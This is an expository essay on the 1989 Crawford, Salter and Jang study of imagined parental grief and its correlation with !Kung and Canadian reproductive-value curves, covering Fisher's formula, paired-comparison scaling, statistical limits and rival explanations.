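# Crawford, Salter and Jang's 1989 grief study and what it shows about evolved motives

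## Why a child's age should matter to grief: reproductive value

In 1989 the psychologists Charles Crawford, Brenda Salter and Kerry Jang published *Human Grief: Is Its Intensity Related to the Reproductive Value of the Deceased?*, a study in which Canadian adults judged how deeply parents would grieve for children who died at different ages. The judged grief rose through childhood and then fell. It correlated more strongly with the reproductive value of the !Kung, a hunter-gatherer people of the Kalahari (0.92), than with that of modern British Columbians (0.64).

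Reproductive value is a demographic measure of roughly how many offspring an individual of a given age can still expect to have. Most parents have never heard of it, but evolutionary psychology gives a reason to expect their grief to follow it. The field treats many emotions as adaptations, traits that exist because they raised reproduction in past environments. It measures success by inclusive fitness, which is an individual's genetic contribution to later generations through its own offspring and its effect on relatives, who carry copies of many of the same genes. A child carries half of each parent's genes and has most or all of its reproduction still to come, so few events can reduce a parent's inclusive fitness more than a child's death. Parents who felt strongly about keeping their children alive left more descendants, who inherited the feeling.

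### The reason for a feeling and the feeling itself

None of this requires a parent to think about descendants. A person recoils from rotten meat because of the smell. Disgust evolved because ancestors who recoiled caught fewer infections, but the person feels it without estimating the risk of infection. Similarly, a mother grieves for a particular boy and the life he would have had. If the strength of her grief also varies with the number of children he would have fathered, that is because of how selection shaped human emotions, and she need not be thinking about those children.

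The mathematical literature also distinguishes what selection produces from what motivates individuals. Grafen (2006), in *A theory of Fisher's reproductive value*, concludes that natural selection tends to produce individuals who "act as if maximising their reproductive value", which is compatible with almost any psychology. Eliezer Yudkowsky's later argument from the grief study depends on the same distinction. He holds that people are adaptation-executers, meaning that they run the mechanisms selection built whether or not those mechanisms still raise fitness.

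Grief is hard to explain as an adaptation, though, because it begins when the child is beyond help. Reynolds, Boutwell and colleagues (2020), in *Child mortality and parental grief*, argue that prolonged grief probably harmed the fitness of the people who felt it, so its ubiquity is puzzling. May (2026), in *Why Do We Grieve?*, suggests that adult grief may have no function of its own and may be an unavoidable consequence of emotions that are useful in childhood, when even a temporary separation from a close relative matters. *Evolutionizing grief* (2013) instead argues that the symptoms do have functions. Some push the griever to seek reunion while there is hope of it, and others, such as rumination and sadness, help the griever disengage once the death is certain.

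The prediction about age can hold whether or not grief itself is useful. Grief might be useless but come with attachment. Nesse (2005) remarks that most people sense a tie between grief and the meaning of their relationships, and that a world without grief would be spared vast suffering but might lose something else, though we don't know what. If selection set the strength of parents' attachment according to each child's worth to the parents' fitness, then their grief would reflect the strength of that attachment. The grief predicted at each age would then depend on how much a child of that age was worth to the parents' fitness.

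### Fisher's measure

The idea of reproductive value comes from the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher. Biologists usually credit his 1930 book, as Grafen does, but Fisher (1927) had already set out the idea in *The Actuarial Treatment of Official Birth Records*, where he urged British registrars to record the ages of parents. He complained that life insurance had given actuaries an exact way of handling deaths by age, but nobody had a commercial reason to do the same for births. He pointed out that an epidemic that kills mostly old people may hardly affect the size of later generations, while a war that kills fewer people may affect it a great deal if they are young men. Similarly, a shipload of adolescent emigrants represents a potential population much larger than the number aboard, while a shipload of elderly emigrants represents almost none. Fisher was comparing only effects on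 the balance of births and deaths, not people's economic worth.

In current usage, the reproductive value of a class of individuals is the contribution a member can expect to make to the population's future gene pool (Borger, Komdeur and colleagues, 2023, *The estimation of reproductive values from pedigrees*). Grafen adds that a parent's reproductive value equals the sum of its shares in the reproductive values of its offspring. This matters for grief because it makes a child's value part of the parent's own.

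For individuals who differ only in age, the formula is:

v(x)/v(0) = (e^(rx) / l(x)) ∫ e^(−ry) l(y) m(y) dy, with the integral running from y = x to infinity

Here v(x) is the reproductive value of an individual of age x, and v(0) is that of a newborn. The term l(x) is the fraction of newborns still alive at age x, and m(y) is the rate at which individuals of age y produce offspring, counting one sex only (daughters of mothers or, in Fisher's version, sons of fathers). The population grows at rate r per year, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

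The product l(y)m(y) is the chance of being alive at age y multiplied by the birth rate at that age, which gives the number of offspring a newborn can expect to have at y. The integral adds these up over every age from x onward. Dividing by l(x) accounts for the individual having already reached x. The two exponential terms discount offspring who arrive later, as a lender discounts a future payment. Fisher took this comparison with compound interest from Malthus and defined r as the interest rate at which a newborn's expected offspring have a present value of exactly 1. That makes v(0) equal to 1, and reproductive value at every other age is measured against it. The choice of scale doesn't affect the comparison because, as Borger and colleagues point out, only the ratios between reproductive values are meaningful.

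### A worked example

When a population neither grows nor shrinks, r is zero and both exponential terms equal 1. The formula then reduces to the simpler one in *How does the reproductive value change over the lifespan?*, a background page for students from Oxford University Press. It multiplies the chance of surviving from now to each future age by the birth rate at that age, and adds the results.

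In an invented population of constant size, 80% of newborns reach age 1, 60% reach age 15, and nobody has children before 15. Because the population's size is constant, 100 newborn girls will have 100 daughters between them. Only the 60 girls who reach 15 can have those daughters, so a girl who has reached 15 can expect 100/60, or 1.67. The 80 girls alive at age 1 can expect the same 100 daughters between them, an average of 1.25 each. Reproductive value is therefore 1 at birth, 1.25 at age 1 and 1.67 at age 15.

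No girl reproduces between birth and 15, but her reproductive value rises because a newborn's expected reproduction is an average that includes those who will die early, and a girl of 15 is known not to be one of them. If 99% of newborns reached 15, the value at 15 would be 100/99, or about 1.01, times the value at birth, so it would barely rise during childhood.

Differentiating the formula gives the general rule. If μ(x) is the death rate at age x, the slope of the curve is

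v′(x) = (r + μ(x)) v(x) − m(x)

Before reproduction starts, m(x) is zero, so in a constant population the value grows at the rate at which children of that age are dying. It therefore rises fastest when children are most likely to die, which in a high-mortality population is the first year or two. Later, as births begin, the last term comes to outweigh the others and the value falls. Fisher put the peak at about 20 and noted that the value then falls as the years for having children pass, whether or not the person has had any. It reaches zero when reproduction ends.

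Population growth adds a second source of increase. A girl of 15 will have her children about fifteen years sooner than a newborn will, and early offspring count for more because, as Borger and colleagues explain, they contribute sooner to the spread of the parent's genes. Up to the age of first reproduction the effect is simply to multiply the value by e^(rx). For the two invented populations, the value at 15 comes out as follows (a newborn always counts as 1):

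| Survival to age 15 | Shrinking 1% a year | Constant size | Growing 1% a year | Growing 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.43 | 1.67 | 1.94 | 2.25 |
| 99% | 0.87 | 1.01 | 1.17 | 1.36 |

Population growth can make reproductive value rise through childhood even where few children die, but the rise is gradual. At 1% growth a year, it would take 22 years to add the 25% that the high-mortality population gains between birth and the first birthday. Where few children die and the population is shrinking, a 15-year-old can have a lower reproductive value than a newborn.

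### Dangerous childhoods and safe ones

Real populations differ in the same way. Crawford, Salter and Jang plotted national reproductive value curves from the vital statistics that the demographers Nathan Keyfitz and Wilhelm Flieger had compiled. The curves for industrialized countries lack the sharp early rise.

The grief study depends on the contrast between the !Kung and British Columbian reproductive-value curves. An adaptation fits its ancestral environment, the past conditions under which selection shaped it. For most of human history those conditions included very high infant and child mortality, as Reynolds and colleagues stress. If selection matched parental feeling to reproductive value under those conditions, that feeling should rise steeply over a child's early years, even in a Canadian suburb where nearly every baby grows up. If people instead adjust their feelings to the prospects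 of the children around them, their grief should change little between infancy and the teens. Comparing grief with only one population's curve could not distinguish these possibilities well, since every such curve eventually falls as the reproductive years run out. Childhood is the most useful period to compare because the two curves have different shapes there.

### The study of bereaved parents that came first

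In *When a Child Dies*, Littlefield and Rushton (1986) asked whether sociobiology, the study of social behavior as a product of natural selection, could predict who grieves most and for whom. They had 263 bereaved parents rate how intensely they and their immediate families grieved. They based their predictions on parental investment (what each parent puts into a child), paternal uncertainty (a man can be mistaken about which children are his), and the "propagation potential" of parents and children, which is close to reproductive value.

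Many of their findings matched the predictions. Mothers grieved more than fathers. Parents grieved more for healthy children than for unhealthy ones, more for sons than for daughters, and more for children who resembled them. Among the grandparents, the mother's mother grieved most, the mother's father and the father's mother came next, and the father's father grieved least. The mother's brothers and sisters grieved more than the father's.

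The ranking of the grandparents is the most impressive of these results, because counting the links of uncertain paternity between each grandparent and the child predicts it. The maternal grandmother has none, the maternal grandfather and paternal grandmother each have one, and the paternal grandfather has two. The observed order matches these counts. But the bereaved parents supplied all the ratings, including those for their relatives, and a mother probably sees more of her own mother's grief than of her father-in-law's. The ranking would also be much the same if the mother's relatives spent more time with the children.

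The preference for sons fits the theory less well than it first appears to. Fisher noted that because every child has one father and one mother, the two sexes contribute equally to later generations. Where the sexes are equally numerous, the average son therefore has the same reproductive value as the average daughter. Predicting a preference for sons requires a further premise, usually that a son in good condition can father more children than any daughter could bear. Consistent with this premise, Littlefield and Rushton found that parents grieved more for healthy sons than for all other children. But the premise also implies that an unhealthy son has lower reproductive value than an unhealthy daughter, since weak males often leave no offspring, and the study found no difference in grief between those two groups.

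None of these results concerns the child's age, although a child's propagation potential depends on age more than on almost anything else. Littlefield and Rushton predicted only the direction of a difference, such as more grief for healthy children than for unhealthy ones. Crawford's group studied age using reproductive value, which has a relative magnitude at every age, so they could compare its curve with measured grief point by point.

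### Why the parent's age should matter too

Crawford, Salter and Jang thought the parent's age should matter as well as the child's, because the parent's own reproductive value depends on it. Suppose two mothers in the invented high-mortality population each have one living child, a daughter aged 1 whose reproductive value is 1.25. One mother is 20 and can expect 1.6 more daughters, while the other is 44 and can expect 0.05. If the child dies, the younger mother loses 44% of her total reproductive prospects (1.25 out of 2.85) and the older one loses 96% (1.25 out of 1.30).

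The mothers' ages matter because they change how much each should be willing to risk for her child. The percentages alone would not affect selection, since both women lose the same 1.25. Borger and colleagues describe an "asset protection principle", by which individuals with a large reproductive future should be the least inclined to endanger it to reproduce now. Suppose a mother must take a 10% risk of dying to save her daughter. For the 20-year-old, that risk means an expected loss of 0.16 daughters, so it is worth taking only if it raises the child's chance of survival by at least 13 percentage points. For the 44-year-old, the expected loss is 0.005, and an improvement of less than half a point is enough. The younger mother can also replace part of what she lost, and can do so sooner if the death of a nursing infant restores her fertility. Selection should therefore have made older parents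 more attached to the children they have, and if grief reflects attachment, they should grieve more when one dies.

In real families, this prediction is hard to separate from the one about the child. Parents and children age together, so bereaved parents of older children are, on average, older themselves. If the parents of a ten-year-old grieve more than the parents of an infant, the cause might be the ten-year-old's higher reproductive value, the parents' lower chance of having another child, or both.

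## How the study measured imagined grief, and what it found

A researcher can use imaginary families to vary the child's age while keeping the parent's age the same. Crawford, Salter and Jang asked Canadian adults to imagine that a parent had lost two sons, or two daughters, of different ages in a car accident. The subjects had to choose which child the parent would grieve for more.

The children's ages were 1 day and 1, 2, 6, 10, 13, 17, 20, 30 and 50 years. Three of these fall within the first two years of life, where the !Kung and Canadian curves should differ most in slope, so the ages suit a comparison of the two. Every child also dies of the same cause, an accident. In real life, newborns and teenagers tend to die of different causes, and a parent's grief may depend on whether the death was sudden or preventable.

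Some of the possible pairs are strange. No woman has both a newborn and a 50-year-old, so a subject comparing the two would have to picture an elderly father with a second family, or ignore the problem. We can probably learn less about parental feeling from answers about such a family than from answers about a 6-year-old and a 10-year-old.

The researchers also distinguished parents of high, moderate and low reproductive value, which in practice means younger and older parents. However, asking subjects to choose between two children of one parent can't test the prediction that older parents grieve more. Suppose a young mother's grief would be 6 for a ten-year-old and 4 for a baby, while an older mother's would be 9 and 7. Subjects who judged both women correctly would choose the ten-year-old each time, so their answers wouldn't show that the older mother grieves more. To test the prediction,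 a researcher has to ask which of two parents would grieve more for a child of the same age.

### How many people took part

Second-hand accounts disagree about the number of subjects. Yudkowsky (2009), in *An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment*, gives 221, while the other reported figure is 436. A possible explanation, though only a guess, is that 221 counts part of the sample, such as the raters of one sex, since it is about half of 436 and the larger figure comes with a fuller description of the procedure.

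Having 221 subjects rather than 436 would raise the standard error by only about one or two percentage points. If every subject judged every pair, the standard error on an evenly split choice would be about 3.4 percentage points with 221 people and 2.4 with 436. If each subject judged only one sex of child and one type of parent, there would be six groups of about 37 or 73 people, and the standard errors would be roughly 8 and 6 points. Averaging across many pairs would then remove some of that noise.

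### Judging other people's grief

The subjects were adults in general, and some had presumably never had a child. Littlefield and Rushton had instead taken their ratings from bereaved parents. But one parent may call "severe" what another calls "moderate", and a mother whose son died at 2 can't report how she would have felt had he died at 10. In a forced choice, the same person compares both ages and doesn't have to rate the grief at either.

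The disadvantage is that the answers show what people believe about grief. If Canadians generally think a newborn's death is easier to bear because the parents have hardly known the baby, their choices will reflect that belief whether or not it is true.

Yudkowsky concedes that using imagined grief looks like a weakness, but argues that it is what an evolutionary psychologist should want to measure. The prospect of grief makes a parent guard a living child, whereas grief after the death comes too late to save that child. This is a good point, and it suggests how selection could have shaped the strength of an emotion that seems useless when it arrives. But it applies most directly to parents imagining the loss of their own children. Crawford's subjects imagined somebody else's loss, and could have drawn on novels or on funerals they had attended without feeling the dread that makes a parent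 careful.

Yudkowsky infers from the study's high correlation that a large group of adults can apparently judge parental grief accurately. But the study correlated their judgments with reproductive value, so the result is evidence of accuracy only if real grief follows reproductive value, which is the hypothesis under test. He also believes the results agree with closer studies of parental grief and the child's age. Those studies would be better evidence, but he names none of them.

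### Turning choices into a curve

A set of choices gives only percentages, such as the share of subjects who chose the 10-year-old over the newborn. To turn these into a grief curve, Crawford's group used comparative judgment, a method that the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone developed from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. A psychophysicist might ask people which of two weights feels heavier. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone noted that others had already applied such methods to handwriting and English composition, and he proposed to do the same for social values. He admitted that this required compromises "that the psychophysicist would not tolerate". One difficulty is that researchers can check a judgment about weights with a scale, but they have no comparable way to check judgments about social values or grief.

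The method assumes that people's impressions of each item vary around a typical value, following the bell-shaped normal curve. If two children's typical values are far apart, the impressions rarely overlap and nearly everybody chooses the same child. If the values are close, the choices split almost evenly. In the simplest version, the share of people who choose child A over child B is

P(A over B) = Φ(s(A) − s(B))

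where s(A) and s(B) are the children's positions on the grief scale, and Φ(z) is the fraction of a normal curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. The researcher observes the percentage and works backwards to the distance:

| Share choosing child A | Distance between A and B on the scale |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 69% | 0.5 |
| 84% | 1.0 |
| 93% | 1.5 |
| 98% | 2.0 |

In an invented example, 84% of subjects choose a 10-year-old over a newborn, 69% choose the 10-year-old over a 30-year-old, and 69% choose the 30-year-old over the newborn. The 84% result puts the 10-year-old about 1.0 above the newborn, and each 69% result corresponds to a gap of about 0.5. If the newborn's position is 0, the 30-year-old's is about 0.5 and the 10-year-old's is about 1.0.

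These percentages fit together perfectly because two steps of 0.5 make 1.0, but real percentages rarely do. If 90% had chosen the 10-year-old over the newborn, that comparison would imply a distance of 1.28, while the other two distances would still add up to 1.0. Researchers usually handle this by averaging over all the comparisons, which here gives positions of about 0, 0.59 and 1.19. These positions imply that 88% should prefer the 10-year-old to the newborn and 72% should make each of the other two choices, which is close to the invented answers. With ten ages there are 45 possible pairs but only nine distances to estimate once one age is set at zero, so a researcher who uses all the pairs can check how well a single scale describes people's choices.

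### What a distance on the scale means

The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 0 for a newborn doesn't mean that parents feel nothing when a newborn dies, and a child who scores 1.0 isn't grieved for twice as much as one who scores 0.5. This doesn't affect a correlation, which stays the same if you add 3 to every score on one variable or double them all.

A more serious limitation is that the method bases the distances between ages on how much the subjects agree. Almost everybody would choose $10 over $9, so the method would place the two sums far apart although they differ by only a dollar. Likewise, if nearly all the subjects thought a 6-year-old's death would be slightly worse than a newborn's, the grief curve would rise steeply between those ages. A steep section can therefore mean a large difference in expected grief, a widely shared opinion about a small one, or some of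 each. This affects what the correlations measure, because the comparison with reproductive value depends on the relative size of the steps as well as their order.

The simplest version of the method also assumes that impressions vary equally for every item. That could be wrong for newborns, because some people may think that losing a baby on its first day is the cruelest death of all, while others may think that the parents have barely begun to bond with it. If this disagreement made the spread of the differences 1.5 times as large, a true distance of 1.0 between the 10-year-old and the newborn would produce a 75% majority instead of 84%, and the method would underestimate the distance at 0.67.

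### The two sets of reproductive values

For the Canadian comparison, Crawford's group used the reproductive values of men and women in British Columbia. The !Kung figures, from Nancy Howell's book *Demography of the Dobe !Kung* (1979), covered only women, so the group used the women's curve for sons as well as daughters.

The substitution probably makes little difference in early childhood, when the chance of survival mostly determines the curve for both sexes, but it matters more at later ages. Some men have children after the age at which women reach menopause, so a women's curve puts a 50-year-old son's reproductive value at about zero when it may be higher. Men's reproductive value also peaks later where husbands are usually older than their wives. The two headline correlations therefore differ both in the population used and in whether the reproductive values include men.

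### The shape of the grief curve

In a summary that Yudkowsky quotes from *The Moral Animal* (1994), Robert Wright writes that the expected grief rose with the child's age until just before adolescence and then began to fall. The subjects thus expected parents to grieve less for a baby than for a schoolchild, even though the baby loses more years of life. They also expected less grief for a grown son or daughter than for a schoolchild, even though the parents have known the adult longer.

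If that summary is right, grief peaks slightly earlier than the theory predicts. Grief that followed reproductive value exactly would normally keep rising into the teens, until people start to have children. The discrepancy may be small, because relatively few children die between 10 and 15, even in dangerous environments, and reproductive value is nearly flat over those years. The study also included no ages between 10 and 13 or between 13 and 17, so it could locate the peak only to within a few years.

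### The correlations

Yudkowsky reports correlations of 0.64 for British Columbians and 0.92 for the !Kung. Both use the combined ratings, which pool male and female raters as well as sons and daughters. Each correlation compares the average rating for an age with the reproductive value at that age, so it has ten data points, one for each age, not one for each of the hundreds of subjects. Squaring the correlations shows that a straight-line relationship with reproductive value accounts for 41% of the variation in grief between ages with the British Columbian values and 85% with the !Kung values.

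The three invented children show how the same grief scores can fit one population much better than another. Suppose that only 62.5% of newborns in a dangerous environment reach age 10, which raises reproductive value to 1.6 at that age, while nearly all newborns in a safe environment do. In both environments, a 30-year-old has half the reproductive value of a 10-year-old.

| Age | Grief score | Reproductive value, dangerous childhood | Reproductive value, safe childhood |
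|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with grief | | 0.72 | 0 |

In the safe population, the newborn and the 10-year-old have equal reproductive values but the lowest and highest grief scores, so the correlation disappears. The British Columbian correlation fell much less, presumably because the study included more adult ages, at which grief and reproductive value both decline in any population. The low grief scores for the youngest children are the most likely cause of the gap between 0.64 and 0.92.

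*Psychobiological and Evolutionary Perspectives on Coping and Health Characteristics Following Loss*, a twin study, notes that Crawford's group also found that grief correlated more strongly with reproductive value than with the age of the deceased. This counts against the simplest rival account, that parents grieve in proportion to the years they have spent with a child. But it is a weak test, because almost any measure that peaks in late childhood would have done better than age, whether or not it had anything to do with reproduction. An ordinary correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and grief that rises and then falls with age can't follow one. In the invented example, grief correlates with age at only 0.33.

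The researchers also broke the results down by the sex of the child and of the rater. The separate correlations were reportedly in the 0.80s and 0.90s, so the 0.92 doesn't depend on pooling the groups. The correlations were higher for sons than for daughters, and higher when the raters were women.

### Which results the theory predicted

Imagined grief correlated more strongly with reproductive value than with age, which fits the study's main prediction. Yudkowsky remarks that nobody would have thought of running such a study without evolutionary psychology, and he is probably right that nobody would otherwise have looked up the birth and death rates of the !Kung. But a psychologist could have guessed the rise and fall of grief from ordinary ideas about parents, since subjects with no knowledge of the theory produced that pattern from the same ideas.

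The more distinctive finding is that grief fit the !Kung values better. Wright calls the pattern "almost exactly what a Darwinian would predict" given the demography of the ancestral environment.

Grief for sons matched the !Kung curve more closely than grief for daughters did, which is harder to explain. The !Kung values came from women, so if the subjects had judged each sex by its own reproductive value, grief for daughters should have matched the curve at least as well. The result suggests that people apply one general idea of how grief changes with a child's age to both sexes, or that the difference is noise.

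The result for female raters may have arisen because women pay more attention to how parents feel, or imagine it more accurately. Sample size could also explain it. If more women than men took part, random error would have distorted the women's average judgments less, which alone tends to raise a correlation.

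## How much the correlation can prove

The correlation of 0.92 is calculated from only ten data points, the average scores for the ten ages, so a significance test would have 8 degrees of freedom (fitting a straight line uses up two). In *An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment*, Yudkowsky calls a correlation that high from 221 people "pretty strong evidence", but even a thousand more subjects would only make each average more precise, without adding data points.

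The averaging also helps explain why the correlation is as high as 0.92. Most correlations in psychology compare two scores for each person, and individual answers are noisy because people who take the same questionnaire twice rarely score exactly the same. Averaging over hundreds of people removes most of that noise, so correlations between averages tend to be much higher. Yudkowsky thinks this is the highest correlation he has seen in any evolutionary psychology experiment, but when someone picks out a result because it is the highest, luck has probably contributed to it, as he acknowledges.

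### Ten points

The standard way to put an interval around a correlation is Fisher's transformation. It converts the correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of points. For the !Kung correlation of 0.92, with n = 10, z is 1.59 and the standard error is 0.38, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.85 to 2.33. Converted back, that is a correlation between 0.69 and 0.98. For the British Columbian correlation of 0.64, the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.90, so the true correlation could be close to zero or nearly as high as the !Kung one.

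The overlap between the two intervals doesn't settle whether the !Kung values really fit better, because both correlations use the same grief scores. A chance error in the score for 6-year-olds, for example, would affect both. A proper test of the difference also requires the correlation between the two reproductive-value curves. Williams's test, a standard method for comparing two correlations that share a variable, would give a p-value of about 0.08 if that correlation were 0.6 and about 0.015 if it were 0.8. The p-value falls because two similar curves should fit the same scores about equally well, so a given gap in fit is harder to attribute to chance.

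These calculations assume that each age supplies independent information, but according to a 2020 critique on the blog Science Is Shiny, the ages don't. Grief and reproductive value both change smoothly with age, so someone who knows the grief score for a 1-year-old can guess the score for a 2-year-old. Two smooth series easily produce a very high correlation even if they are unrelated. If the ten ages carried only as much information as five independent ones, the interval around 0.92 would stretch from 0.20 to 0.99.

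One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected to the small number of ages, then withdrew the objection. The reader reasoned that both sets of numbers have little sampling error, because each grief score averages many people's judgments and the !Kung values describe a whole population instead of a random sample. This is a good reason to expect that the same study of the same two peoples would give roughly 0.92 again. But it doesn't establish whether the match would hold for other ages or other foragers, or whether reproductive value had any part in producing it.

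### Other curves of the same shape

Data on the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people of northern Tanzania, make it possible to try some alternatives. Blurton Jones (2015) lists Hadza reproductive value at every age for both sexes in *SI for ch13 Measuring RS*, a supplement to his book on Hadza demography. The table below gives his values at the study's ten ages, beside two invented columns. One is a modern curve for a population of constant size in which nearly every child survives. The other is a rule for judging grief that leaves out reproduction.

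| Age | Hadza women | Hadza men | Invented modern curve | Invented grief rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 0.97 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 40.7 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 43.8 |
| 6 | 1.77 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 55.2 |
| 10 | 1.93 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 65.0 |
| 13 | 2.10 | 1.63 | 1.00 | 62.0 |
| 17 | 2.23 | 1.77 | 1.00 | 58.0 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 1.89 | 0.90 | 55.0 |
| 30 | 1.23 | 1.55 | 0.35 | 45.0 |
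| 50 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 25.0 |

The rule multiplies the years of life lost, assuming a lifespan of 75, by the strength of the parents' bond, which grows steadily from half strength at birth to full strength at age 10. A newborn's death gives 37.5 (75 years at half strength), and a 10-year-old's gives 65 (65 years at full strength). Under this rule, grief rises until just before adolescence and then falls, as Wright says it did in the study. The rule's predictions correlate at 0.95 with the Hadza women's curve and at 0.64 with the modern curve.

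Those figures are very close to the reported 0.92 and 0.64. The closeness is partly luck, and it depends on how strong the bond is at birth:

| Bond at birth | Correlation with Hadza women | Correlation with modern curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Half strength | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 70% | 0.87 | 0.92 |

When the bond starts at 70%, grief rises only gently in childhood and the modern curve fits better. So the gap between the study's two correlations probably reflects Canadians' expectation that grief would rise quite steeply over the early years. It doesn't show why they expected this. They might have had an evolved sense of a child's reproductive prospects, or they might have thought that parents love a child more as they get to know it and that an early death is a greater waste.

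Psychologists and sociologists have proposed several such ideas. A Lumen Learning textbook asserts that a mother bonds more with a child as it gets older and so grieves more. *Do Social Timing and Gender Matter to Parental Depression*, a study of bereaved parents in China, draws on exchange theory, in which parents invest in young children and expect repayment later. Such a parent would lose most if a child died after the years of investment but before the repayment. A belief in children's innocence would make a child's death seem worse than an adult's, but would not by itself make a 10-year-old's death seem worse than a baby's.

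Age 50 alone accounts for 53% of the total squared deviation from the mean in the Hadza women's curve, so any grief score that is low at 50 will tend to correlate well with it. The invented modern curve doesn't rise in childhood, yet it correlates with the Hadza women's curve at 0.73, only because both fall in adulthood. If the !Kung and British Columbian curves were also correlated at 0.73, Williams's test would give a p-value of about 0.04 for the gap between the study's two correlations, without allowing for the similarity of neighboring ages. Leaving out age 50 lowers the half-strength rule's correlation with the modern curve from 0.64 to 0.22, but lowers its correlation with the Hadza women's curve only from 0.95 to 0.91. The lower of the study's two correlations may therefore be due largely to the unsurprising judgment that parents would grieve less for a 50-year-old.

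### What reproductive value leaves out

The Science Is Shiny critique also argues that reproductive value ignores parenting, and so can hardly explain how a parental emotion evolved. This goes too far, since the main evolutionary benefit of parental care is the child's future offspring. But the measure does omit how much care the child still needs. A newborn needs years of food and attention that its mother could give to other children, whereas a 17-year-old needs little more. Yudkowsky wonders whether the correlation would be even higher if researchers subtracted the care still needed to raise the child and ignored what the parents had already provided.

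Suppose that raising a Hadza girl takes 0.5 from her mother on the same scale, spread evenly over 15 years. Subtracting what the mother has yet to give lowers the newborn's value from 0.97 to 0.47. The 10-year-old still needs only a third of the total, so her value falls from 1.93 to 1.76. Her value therefore rises from twice the newborn's to almost four times the newborn's. Children probably do need support for about 15 years. Blurton Jones (2024), in *Controversies and Unfinished Business in Hadza Demography and Evolutionary Ecology*, reports that Hadza children find only about half of their own daily calories before the age of 15 or so, and that !Kung children find even less.

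This correction may not help the theory. It makes the early rise steeper, but it also widens the gap between a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old from 0.30 to 0.47. The Canadians' grief curve had already begun to fall by 17, so the correction would worsen the mismatch around the peak.

Reproductive value also omits help to relatives. It is zero for a woman of 50, but Blurton Jones recounts that weaned Hadza children grew better when their grandmothers spent more time foraging. A 50-year-old daughter can still add to her parents' descendants by feeding her grandchildren, so her death would reduce her parents' inclusive fitness. Because age 50 has so much influence on the correlation, a more realistic value for that age could change the result noticeably.

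### The !Kung as stand-ins for the past

Crawford's group used the !Kung to represent the ancestral environment, but Yudkowsky notes that they may not be typical. *Between Zeus and the Salmon* (1997) describes them as hunter-gatherers who had varying degrees of contact and trade with other groups until the 1970s, then took up a mixture of foraging, farming and wage labor. Their diet and movements may differ a good deal from those of foragers 50,000 years ago.

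For this study, though, only their births and deaths matter. Blurton Jones places Hadza mortality between that of the !Kung, whose life expectancy at birth was about 30 years, and that of the Ache of Paraguay, at about 37. !Kung fertility was lower than the Hadza's, and Ache fertility was higher. The effects of these differences partly cancel. More child deaths make the !Kung curve rise faster in childhood, but fewer births and more deaths also slow population growth, which makes the curve rise more slowly. The reverse holds for the Ache. A Hadza or Ache curve would therefore probably have had much the same shape and produced a similar correlation.

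The correlation could depend as much on which sex's reproductive value is used as on which people's. Hadza men's reproductive value peaks at 21, four years later than the women's, and at 50 it is still a tenth of its peak. Across the study's ten ages, the men's and women's curves correlate at 0.93. The Canadians' grief scores correlated about as strongly with the !Kung women's curve.

The !Kung values also contain some error unrelated to sampling, because the !Kung, like the Hadza, kept no record of their ages and researchers had to estimate them. Howell relied heavily on stable population models, which use tables from large, well-studied populations to fill gaps in the data from a small one. Blurton Jones avoided such tables for the Hadza, but found little unusual when he compared his results with them, which suggests that Howell's approach did not distort the !Kung values much.

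A harder problem for the evolutionary reading is that childhood was also dangerous outside forager societies. Blurton Jones notes that the Hadza's demography differed little from that of Europe before the late 1700s. Only two or three centuries ago, many Canadians' ancestors lost a large share of their children. If those families learned not to invest too much feeling in a newborn, their descendants might have picked up the attitude from stories, religion or funeral customs. This cultural inheritance would also make modern grief fit an older population's curve, without any genetic adaptation to forager life.

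### Whether the prediction came first

Critics of Yudkowsky's post complained that researchers who compare enough things will always find two that correlate, and can then invent an evolutionary story to connect them. One reader pointed out that a good fit to either the Canadian or the !Kung values would have counted as a success, on the grounds that people track current or past reproductive value, respectively. An intermediate result could have counted as a mixture of the two.

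The blogger Scott Alexander, posting as Yvain, thought this unfair. He believed the researchers had set out to test evolutionary psychology by predicting that grief would correlate with reproductive value among hunter-gatherers. He admitted he couldn't prove this because the paper was behind a paywall, but he knew of many similar studies designed as tests. He argued that if the theory predicted the result in advance and its rivals didn't, we should have more confidence in the theory.

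He is probably right about the general prediction. Littlefield and Rushton based predictions on a child's "propagation potential" in 1986, and the title of the 1989 paper asks whether grief is related to reproductive value. The theory could also have failed, since neither population's curve would have fit if the subjects had expected grief to keep rising into middle age. A steady fall from birth, in line with the years of life lost, would have been a less clear failure. It correlates with the Hadza women's curve at only 0.46 but with the invented modern curve at 0.92, so it could have been interpreted as grief that tracks present-day reproductive value.

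Evolutionary reasoning allows a better fit with either population, because selection can produce an emotion that adjusts to local conditions or one that doesn't. Psychologists in 1989 didn't usually register their hypotheses in advance, so there is no public record of which population the researchers expected to fit better, or by how much. Alexander's reply also depends on rival theories having failed to predict the result, but ordinary ideas about parents predict much the same rise and fall in grief.

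### Anticipated grief and real grief

Yudkowsky defends the use of imagined grief by arguing that anticipated grief is what makes parents protect their children. If he is right, anticipated grief should affect how parents behave, but this is hard to check because protection also depends on how much difference a parent's effort makes. A toddler beside a road needs more watching than a 12-year-old, so parents may guard the toddler more closely even if they would grieve more for the older child.

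He also suggests that evolution favors parents who learn from the pain of a child's death, recover and go on raising other children. Grief lasts longer than that would seem to require. *Grieving Together* followed 229 bereaved couples and found that their grief was still high 20 months after the death, having declined only slightly since the sixth month.

Some theories hold that grief persists because it has a social function. Wikenigma's *Grief* quotes a paper in *Personality and Social Psychology Review* that calls grief "an honest indicator of commitment". A person who suffers badly after a loss shows others that their attachments are genuine, and the signal is believable because grief harms the person who feels it. On this theory, grief should depend on how close the relationship was, and there is no particular reason for it to follow the fertility of foragers.

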